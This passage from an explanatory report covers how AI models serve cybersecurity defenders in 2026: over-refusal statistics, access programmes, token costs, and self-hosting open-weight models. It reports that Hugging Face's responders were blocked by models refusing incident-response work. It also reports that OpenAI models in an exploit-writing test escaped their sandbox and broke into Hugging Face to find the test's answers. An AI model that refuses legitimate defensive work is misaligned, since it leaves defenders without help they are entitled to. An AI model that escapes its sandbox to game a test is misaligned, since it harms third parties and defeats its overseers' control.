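In their one experiment on authorisation, the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from refused prompts, kept the technical request and asked again. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the researchers describe rewriting only the prompts that had been refused. A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so part of the fall may have come from asking twice.

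All three models date from 2024, and companies have since changed both their training and their filters. Newer models may understand context better, but Fable 5's wide margin could block more than the older models did. The study therefore can't be used to estimate a refusal rate for late 2026. It is still good evidence that the problem existed, because even if a third of the refusals it counted were false alarms, the models would have turned down about one in twelve requests from students defending their systems.

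### Figures for the 2026 models

OpenAI has published refusal figures for its newer models, but only for advanced offensive work. In its August test, Daybreak Blue access barely raised the share of these requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed, although OpenAI says Blue removes Sol's system-level filters. Nearly all the remaining refusals must therefore have come from the model's own training.

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a request for a program that would get past Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies. Sol refused whether the filters were on or off. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model from the spring, also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Security researchers had complained that the older model kept refusing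 requests, so OpenAI trained the new one to refuse less.

OpenAI wants its public models to refuse requests like the one about Keychain, so Sol's low score means the safeguards are working as planned. The test did not measure how often Sol refuses to explain a suspicious log entry, which a water utility would need to know. Axios reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gave no number, and Anthropic's "large fraction" of low-risk requests is no more precise.

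### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure on a 2026 model happened during a real attack. In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, through flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the agents had stolen credentials and moved through several clusters (groups of linked servers). The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

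OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal run of ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. OpenAI had switched off its filters and reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. By the next day, the models had administrator-level control in several clusters.

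Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its responders then had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. They wanted to establish the order of events, find out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They also needed indicators of compromise, the traces that help a team recognise the same intruder elsewhere.

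For this they submitted large volumes of material from the attack to commercial models, including the agents' commands, their exploit code and traces of the channels used to send them instructions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

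The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

These refusals look like mistakes under Anthropic's own rules, which class log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign. But the responders were submitting real exploit code in bulk, as an attacker trying to improve it might. Even people had trouble interpreting what the agents left behind. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the attack, wrote for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Its team could not tell scattered code from the test apart from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide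 deep inside a system.

Hugging Face has an interest in how people understand the incident, because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has long opposed restrictions on them. He argued that defenders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or flagging their accounts during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The company's own disclosure was more restrained, describing the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready beforehand.

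OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber within days. Most of its other changes, such as stronger isolation for test environments and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, addressed the cause of the attack and did not help defenders whose requests a filter had blocked. The access tiers that followed in August and October were more relevant to those defenders, since Daybreak Blue and Defense Access both cover incident response. Joining Anthropic's verification programme in July would not have loosened the safeguards on Fable. Both companies had been developing their schemes since the spring, so the incident may have had little to do with these changes.

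A team still has to join Defense Access before an attack begins. The agents were active against Hugging Face for about four days, and Anthropic's current target is two days just to decide on an application. Lee advised testing an open-weight model in advance as a fallback, rather than relying on an exception process.

Members can still get refusals at a bad moment, either because a request seems too ambiguous or because of a configuration mistake. For example, according to OpenAI, a program that uses GPT-6.1 Terra must ask for the looser safeguards in every request, or the standard ones apply. An ordinary answer doesn't prove that the setting is right, so a team may discover the mistake only when the model refuses its first piece of malware.

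### The "safety penalty" and the problem of identity

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, calls the burden these refusals place on defenders the "safety penalty". Talos argues that most security teams rent a leading model because they cannot afford to build or run one. When that model refuses a task, an analyst has to do the work by hand. During an intrusion, the lost time helps the intruder, who can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Talos adds that open-weight models have nearly caught up with commercial ones in reasoning, so defenders now gain less from accepting the restrictions.

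Talos wants each organisation to control its own safeguards, which it calls "operational sovereignty", but does not propose removing them all. It recommends that security teams first record how often their models refuse requests, and then have another model ready for the work those models refuse. This advice is sensible even if one rejects the wider argument, because a team that keeps such a record will learn about refusals before an emergency.

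The safeguards also keep some capabilities from attackers. A criminal can avoid them by using an open-weight model, but cannot simply download Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber. Blocking legitimate security work is easier to justify when the restricted models are far ahead of the open ones than for tasks the open models already do well.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made a similar point about the Hugging Face incident. He saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as Forlini reported. Anthropic partly accepts this principle. It wrote in July that letting Fable find a vulnerability is beneficial if many widely available models could find it too, but its safety margin still blocks many requests to find such vulnerabilities.

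Defenders who want looser filters must also address the fact that a filter cannot verify who is asking. If typing "I'm on the blue team" unlocked a model, attackers would type it too, so the claim should carry very little weight as a reason to help. It should count against a request only if attackers make such claims more often than defenders do. The competition data cannot settle that, because all the prompts came from defenders.

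One way to deal with the problem is to judge the request and ignore what users say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five measures:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how technically complex the work is
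- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

The company that sets the safeguards can then decide how much risk to accept for a given defensive benefit. A request to put 17,000 attack records in order would probably offer high benefit at low risk, because defenders often need such work and a timeline of a past attack gives an attacker little help with the next one. A request to improve the exploit code in those records would have a worse balance of benefit and risk, even if it came from the same responder.

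Campbell and colleagues instead want models to analyse the user's intent and take proper account of authorisation, which in real security work is explicit and auditable. A model cannot do this reliably from a conversation alone. It needs outside evidence, which the access programmes provide through identity documents, business records and monitored accounts.

The two remedies suit different work. Judging the content could let an unverified hospital get help with its logs during an attack, but it cannot determine who should get a working exploit, because that depends on who is asking and what they have permission to do. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking penetration testing and exploit development on Fable until it had better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

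## What does the analysis cost, and who pays?

A team that passes the companies' checks still has to pay for what it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A single question costs a few cents, while an agent that searches a large program for flaws can cost thousands of dollars. Someone then has to verify the agent's findings, which often costs more than the search.

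### How token prices work

The companies charge one rate for the text a model reads (input) and a higher rate, usually five times as much, for the text it writes (output). Output includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Input that the model has read recently is cheaper because the company can keep the processed text in a temporary store, or cache. OpenAI bills fresh input, cached input and output at separate rates per million tokens.

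The table below shows prices in dollars per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, an earlier OpenAI list from September, Anthropic's rate card for Mythos 5.1, and the product pages for Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical scan that uses 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, without caching.

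| Model | Who can use it for security work | Input | Cached input | Output | Example scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | $20 | $2 | $100 | $5,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber (September) | Daybreak Red organisations | $12.50 | $1.25 | $75 | $3,250 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Members of Anthropic's verification programme | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $2,500 |
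| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Members of Anthropic's verification programme | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Anyone, with standard safeguards | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $2,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | Daybreak Blue members | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $1,000 |

OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol ran until 30 November, so Blue members may now pay more for that model.

Anthropic's restricted models have become much cheaper. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it charged less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and it cut the price by another 20% in November. OpenAI's specialised models have become more expensive, with GPT-6 Cyber costing 60% more per input token than GPT-5.6 Cyber did in September.

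A newer model can cost more per task even at a lower price per token, because it may use more tokens. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 cost roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at the highest effort setting. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so a security team using it could see a similar rise, although the figure is not for security work.

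### Why agents use so many tokens

Someone who asks a model to explain a suspicious log entry might send 3,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. At Mythos 5.2's prices, that costs about six cents.

An agent works in many steps, and a language model keeps no memory between requests, so the program that runs the agent resends the whole record of the work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, such as part of a file or a test result, the first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Together, the hundred requests contain 10.1 million input tokens, although only 200,000 of them are new.

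Those hundred steps would cost about $202 at GPT-6 Cyber's full input price, or about $25 if the cache worked perfectly. A team that sets up its agents badly can pay eight times as much for the same input.

A thorough search also needs many agents. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source projects in the spring. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Anthropic then started a separate agent on each promising file, in a container with no internet access. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it had either a working demonstration or nothing to report. Another agent then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

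Running the software under test adds a little to the cost. OpenAI charges $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes for a container, depending on memory, so this is rarely a large part of the bill.

Anthropic halves the price of Mythos 5.1 for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits a job like sorting thousands of old alerts, but it suits an agent less well because the agent needs each answer before it can choose its next step. GPT-6 Cyber does not support batch processing, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory.

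### A worked budget

In an illustrative budget, a team pays $5,000 to scan one large codebase with GPT-6 Cyber, using the 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens from the table. The scan reports 100 possible vulnerabilities. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each, which adds $20,000. The total is $25,000, a fifth of which is for the model.

Using Mythos 5.2 instead of GPT-6 Cyber lowers the cost of the scan to $2,000 and the total to $22,000. Although Mythos 5.2 is less than half the price, the team saves only 12% of the total. Caching would save a similar amount: if the cache covered 90% of the input, the GPT-6 Cyber scan would cost about $1,760, plus a small charge for storing the text.

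The number of scans and findings matters more, as the next table shows. All four rows use the same assumptions about tokens, hours and pay.

| Plan for one year | Checking | Total with GPT-6 Cyber | Total with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan, 100 findings | $20,000 | $25,000 | $22,000 |
| One scan, 20 findings | $4,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Monthly scans, 100 new findings each time | $240,000 | $300,000 | $264,000 |
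| Monthly scans, 100 findings at first and 10 new ones each month after | $42,000 | $102,000 | $66,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for software that changes slowly, because most of what the agents find in February will repeat what they found in January. Twelve GPT-6 Cyber scans cost $60,000, more than the $42,000 for checking, so a team with such software could save money by scanning only the code that has changed.

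False findings raise the price of each real one. With GPT-6 Cyber, the team pays about $278 for each real vulnerability if 90 of the 100 findings in the first row are real, and $2,500 if only ten are. A second agent that discards false reports can therefore pay for itself quickly, provided it doesn't also discard real ones.

Two hours per finding is a guess, and the true figure depends on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it should use. A standard tool, Address Sanitizer, detects these automatically, so researchers can separate real errors from false reports with almost no human effort. All 112 flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox this way were real. No such tool can determine whether a town's remote login is too permissive, because the answer depends on who is supposed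 to have access.

Even with that tool, Anthropic paid security contractors to check each report by hand before it went to maintainers. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors' severity ratings exactly matched the model's 89% of the time. That is good enough to help a team decide which reports to check first, but the checks still cost money.

The budget also leaves out the cost of repairing the flaws and installing the patches.

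### What real projects have cost

Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so a defender has to budget for the whole search.

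Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video for many large services, cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that had been there since 2010, along with several others. The security firm depthfirst later reported finding 12 more vulnerabilities in FFmpeg with older models, for about $1,000 of computing. It credits the software around the model for the result. The firm sells that software, and the $1,000 excludes the cost of building it, but the result suggests that a team may not need the newest model for every search.

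Attacks on the mathematics of cryptography have cost more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a project on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Mythos Preview agents worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, with occasional direction from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. They found an attack that halved the method's effective key strength.

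A second project also cost about $100,000. Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It wrote a billion output tokens, which would cost $40,000 at Mythos 5.2's price. Anthropic's researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and writing it up. Two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack worked. Checking the HAWK attack was much easier because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

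OpenAI's November run on Linux was even larger. Radar Digital put its cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 working exploits.

| Project | Model cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, depthfirst | About $1,000 | 12 vulnerabilities |
| FFmpeg, Anthropic | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities, one from 2010 |
| OpenBSD, Anthropic | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
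| HAWK, Anthropic | About $100,000 | An attack that halves the effective key strength |
| Weakened AES, Anthropic | About $100,000 | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best |
| Linux, OpenAI | $1.2 million | 948 working exploits |

The companies that ran these projects chose which ones to publish, and they have more reason to publish a successful search than an expensive one that found nothing. In all but one of the projects, the company used its own model. An ordinary team should expect to get less for its money, at least at first.

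### What a small organisation could afford

Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that organisations running critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, people and time to strengthen their defences. The article gave no amounts, and spending must vary widely between a village water system and a city hospital.

For a hypothetical utility that spends $50,000 a year on security, the first plan in the worked budget would cost half that amount with GPT-6 Cyber. A project like HAWK would cost twice the utility's annual security budget. The Mythos 5.2 scan on its own would take only 4%, so the utility could afford the model far more easily than the engineer who checks the findings. Checking 100 findings takes 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and many utilities have nobody to do it.

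Most small organisations don't need to search an operating system for unknown flaws. Their questions about settings, logs and which patches to install first use far fewer tokens. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine after the July attack. If each event took up 500 tokens, a model would have needed to read about 8.5 million tokens to go through them once. At Mythos 5.2's price that is $68, or $680 for ten readings without the cache. A hospital could pay that during an emergency, but it would find it harder to have approval in place and someone who could act on the answer.

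A town that writes a little of its own software could use Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. In August, Anthropic offered the service only to customers on its Enterprise plan and billed scans as ordinary token use. A person has to approve every patch. An organisation that runs a model privately pays for hardware and staff to maintain it instead of tokens, and few small organisations could afford that either.

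### Who subsidises the work

The two companies have promised well over a billion dollars in help. Nearly all of it is credits (prepaid or donated use of their own models), so maintainers cannot use it to pay rent or hire an engineer.

By August, Anthropic had given $4 million in cash directly to organisations that work on open-source security. It also backs a separate $12.5 million grant programme that the Linux Foundation announced in March. Almeida (2026) lists the other backers as Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programme helps maintainers cope with the large number of AI-generated vulnerability reports, many of them poor. Mark Ryland, a director at AWS Security, said that maintainers needed tools and expertise as well as money. These sums are small compared with the credits, but they can pay for the checking that credits don't cover.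 Public grants may also cover staff, depending on their terms.

Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing. The credits were for partners it had selected, so a water utility could not simply apply for them. An equal split among the roughly 200 organisations in the programme by June would have given each about $500,000. Some, such as Apple and Amazon, could have paid for the work themselves, so the credits probably made a bigger difference to the open-source foundations in the group.

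The Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic launched on 21 August, has $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. It covers three kinds of work:

- patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating scans and repairs in a way that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that a whole class of attack no longer works

Anthropic began with a few large pilot grants, set no closing date, and promised to name the first recipients within weeks. A volunteer who maintains one small library is unlikely to win such a grant directly, but may benefit if a foundation wins one.

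TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) states the fund's main limit: "Credits are not maintainers." A project needs people before it can use the credits. TNW had earlier reported that Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than anyone could patch them. More scanning would lengthen that backlog unless the fund's work on automatic patching succeeds. depthfirst has offered open-source projects up to $5 million in its own credits, which projects also need people to use.

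**OpenAI's credits.** OpenAI's first offers were much smaller, including one of $10 million before Daybreak expanded in the summer. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Teams used Daybreak to review code and settings and to test patches while the systems kept running.

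On 3 September, OpenAI announced a much larger programme in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It committed $1 billion, starting in the United States, to organisations with few security resources, including water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's list of priorities does not include hospitals, but the announcement mentions health systems elsewhere, and the programme also accepts other organisations with limited means.

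OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole amount within six months, by early March 2027. That would require about $167 million of use a month, a very high rate for organisations with little staff time. The access is "subsidized", which need not mean free, and OpenAI did not say what share of the bill recipients would still have to pay or how it would divide the money. It also does not promise applicants an answer by a certain date, and it warns on its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

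No total has been published for the credits awarded so far, so $1 billion is the most that small teams could have received. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI counts that credit at list price, the programme costs the company less than $1 billion, because the list price includes whatever margin it earns.

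The programme does include training and technical support, which are closer to what small teams lack. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends threat warnings and gives emergency help to thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and schools. The pilot gives a first group of government and water-system staff guided training and hands-on help with checking findings and organising repairs. OpenAI has not said how large that group is. It says utilities serving more than half the US population came to a meeting in September, but attending a meeting doesn't by itself fix their systems.

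In the worked budget, every dollar spent on GPT-6 Cyber requires four dollars' worth of engineers' time to check the results. If recipients spent the full $1 billion on similar scans, the checking would cost $4 billion. In practice, recipients will also use the credits for many other things, some of which, such as sorting alerts, will save time. Still, a programme that pays only for the model could leave a small team with a long list of problems and no way to deal with them.

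Discounts also make little difference to the total cost. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), American federal, state, local and tribal governments can use Daybreak Blue at half price from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Daybreak Red stays at full price. At GPT-5.6 Sol's September rate, the discount would cut the cost of the example scan from $1,000 to $500. If the scan still produced 100 findings to check, the total would fall from $21,000 to $20,500, or about 2%.

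### Do credits create dependence on one supplier?

AInauten's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a short commentary on a German AI news site, warns that an organisation whose defences rely on one vendor will negotiate from a weak position later. It advises operators to check how long the offer lasts, who can see their data and how they could leave.

The worry is reasonable because a utility can spend OpenAI's credits only with OpenAI. If it builds its alert handling around those models and the credits run out in March, it must pay the going rate, find more money or stop. OpenAI could also change the price or withdraw the model. Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 for more than two weeks in June and could not have paid to restore access. Both companies also have a commercial reason to win long-term customers. Reuters reported in September that they were preparing to sell shares to the public,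 in a story that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort* (2026).

How much it matters when credits run out depends on the work. If a town uses them to find and fix flaws in its website, the repairs remain. A hospital that uses a model to monitor its network every night has an ongoing cost. Before it starts, it should know what a year would cost at full price and who would monitor the network if the model became unavailable.

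Competition limits the danger somewhat. Anthropic's November price cut put Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer can usually move its prompts and tests to another model with some extra work, but it can't transfer its approval. A team in Daybreak that wants looser safeguards on Claude has to submit a new application to Anthropic, meet different security conditions and wait for a decision.

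Credits can run out, but a team that could not otherwise afford the work is still better off accepting free help with its backlog of known problems. It has good reason to keep scan results, patches and test cases in its own files, and to apply to a second supplier while the first one's credits last. Applying is free but takes staff time, which is what these teams are shortest of.

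## Can a team run its own model instead?

A team can avoid the admission checks and the providers' filters by self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on machines it controls. This requires accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for AI calculations. Few small teams could afford to buy enough accelerators for a strong model, but many could rent them for a few days.

### What self-hosting requires

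Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. Z.ai publishes that model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them for free. The 8-bit version is about 753 gigabytes, so a team that waits for an attack before downloading it loses about 17 hours on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

The accelerators have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts" model: much of it is divided into sections called experts, and only a few of them process each token. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the active part at about 40 billion parameters. Using only some of the experts at a time makes the model faster but saves little memory, because the next token may need different ones.

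A team that runs its own model needs serving software, which loads the weights and handles requests. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from one of the main open-source serving projects, gives a single command that starts the model. The command has to match the chips, drivers and software version, and these change. A later edition of the guide requires newer software and different settings. The team also needs an agent program that gives the model access to logs or code, and someone who can repair the whole setup during an emergency.

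### How much memory GLM-5.2 needs

The model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts 753,329,940,480 in the published files. Z.ai advertises 744 billion for this family of models.

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, saves memory but can make the model worse.

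| Version | Bytes per parameter | Weights alone | Minimum memory, according to vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 1,507 GB | 1,786 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 753 GB | 893 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 377 GB | 558 GB |

An NVIDIA H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The 8-bit version fits with 375 GB to spare, but the 16-bit version needs more than one server.

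Some of the spare memory has to hold the text the model is working on. Lushbinary, a software company, says counting only the weights is a common and costly mistake. Spheron, which rents out accelerators, estimates that one session of a million tokens, the longest GLM-5.2 allows, takes about 80 GB in compact form. Four such sessions would fit by that estimate, but the serving software also needs memory, and vLLM recommends larger B200 chips for sessions of that length. If a team limits sessions to an eighth of the maximum, each takes about 10 GB, and more than thirty could fit at once.

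A 4-bit version leaves more room, although the savings vary. NVIDIA's version is about 465 GB because it compresses only part of the model, and it runs only on newer chips. Phala's *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026) reports cutting the weights from 755 GB to 368 GB on H200s. Phala is a vendor describing its own work, so a team should check that the smaller version still handles the team's tasks.

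The strongest open models need much more memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Holding them in memory would take three H200 servers at one byte per parameter, or two at half a byte. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, is a further-trained version of the same model.

### Buying or renting a server

In 2026, the cloud companies RunPod and Modal charged about $35 to $36 an hour for a server with eight H200 GPUs. At RunPod's price of $35.12, running the server continuously for four days, about as long as the agents were active against Hugging Face, would cost $3,372.

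Manufacturers usually quote prices for such servers individually, so the table below assumes a range of purchase prices, plus $2,000 a month for electricity, cooling and space. It shows how many hours a month a team must use the server before owning becomes cheaper than renting at $35.12 an hour.

| Assumed purchase price | Server lasts 3 years | Server lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 294 hours | 235 hours |
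| $400,000 | 373 hours | 294 hours |
| $500,000 | 452 hours | 354 hours |

For example, a $400,000 server that lasts four years costs $8,333 a month, or $10,333 with running costs. At $35.12 an hour, the same money would rent a server for 294 hours a month, or nearly ten hours a day. If rents fell to $20 an hour, it would cover 517 hours a month.

A security company that monitors customers' networks day and night could easily reach these figures, but a water utility that investigates a few incidents a year could not. The server would cost eight years of the hypothetical utility's $50,000 annual security budget. Maintaining the software would also take time, whether the utility rents or buys. Ten hours a month at $100 an hour would add $12,000 a year.

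Self-hosting can also cost more than paying a provider by the token. vLLM reports just over 70 output tokens a second for a single request on eight H20s, a chip related to the H200. If the rented H200 server ran at that speed for one user, a million output tokens would cost about $139, compared with $40 for Claude Mythos 5.2. The server becomes competitive when several agents share it, because it can answer many requests at once. Anthropic also charges for input, so fewer agents would need to share the server if they read a lot and write little.

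A third option is to pay by the token for an open-weight model hosted by another company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that a long test run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two Claude models. This is the cheapest way to start, but it sends the evidence to an outside company.

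### Who gets the accelerators

Large cloud companies and AI developers order accelerators in huge quantities, often long before delivery. A hospital that wants one server has to buy through a manufacturer or reseller and has little influence over the delivery date. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Only a few companies can supply these at scale, so a shortage of either can delay finished chips even when there are enough processors.

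Renting avoids the wait for delivery, but big customers have an advantage here too. They can reserve capacity for months or years, paying for it whether or not they use it. A team that rents by the hour can only rent what is left, and may find no eight-accelerator server free on the day of an attack. A small reservation would solve this, but it would cost almost as much as constant use.

Export controls affect buyers outside the United States most. A rule that took effect on 16 November adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must also identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026)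 describes the rule as an interim final rule aimed at third-party data centres. Although the rule targets China, a Brazilian hospital could face delays that an American one would not.

Public computing programmes offer the best chance of getting free accelerators. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and the UK's AI Research Resource have awarded computing time to research projects, and Europe's EuroHPC programme also accepts small companies. Applicants have to propose a project and wait for a decision. This process suits a university group building a defensive tool for others, but it is little help to a town that needs to analyse its logs immediately.

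### How well open models do security work

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded in July that the model was probably the best open-weight one for cybersecurity when it was released, but well behind the strongest American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
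|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off, so a member of the public would probably get less help from them than these scores suggest. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

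Most users would run the 8-bit version, which CAISI also tested. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test, and concluded that the compression had not made the model much worse. A 4-bit version would need to be tested separately.

In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 performed as well on short tasks as leading closed models released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it matched a leading closed model released nearly seven months earlier, but AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

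*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and runs on the same eight-H200 server, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3*, so a team already running GLM-5.2 can upgrade without buying hardware. Z.ai reports that the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Barry's *Open-weight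 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

By December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic has released two newer Mythos models since June, so members of its verification programme still have access to a better model.

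Attacking a simulated network is also different from finding an unknown flaw in real software. The testing firm Irregular gave Kimi K3 open-ended research on real targets, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports progress but no verified successes. A maintainer looking for subtle flaws therefore has a good reason to apply for a restricted model, though someone sorting logs probably has less need of it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was competitive on some detection and investigation tasks in tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry.

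Smaller models need much less hardware. NVIDIA has instructions for running GLM-5.3-Flash on four accelerators. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB if each parameter is stored in half a byte, so it can run on a single high-end graphics card. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models, but all the scores above come from very large ones. A team can test a small model on an old incident whose cause the team already knows.

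### What a team gains and takes on

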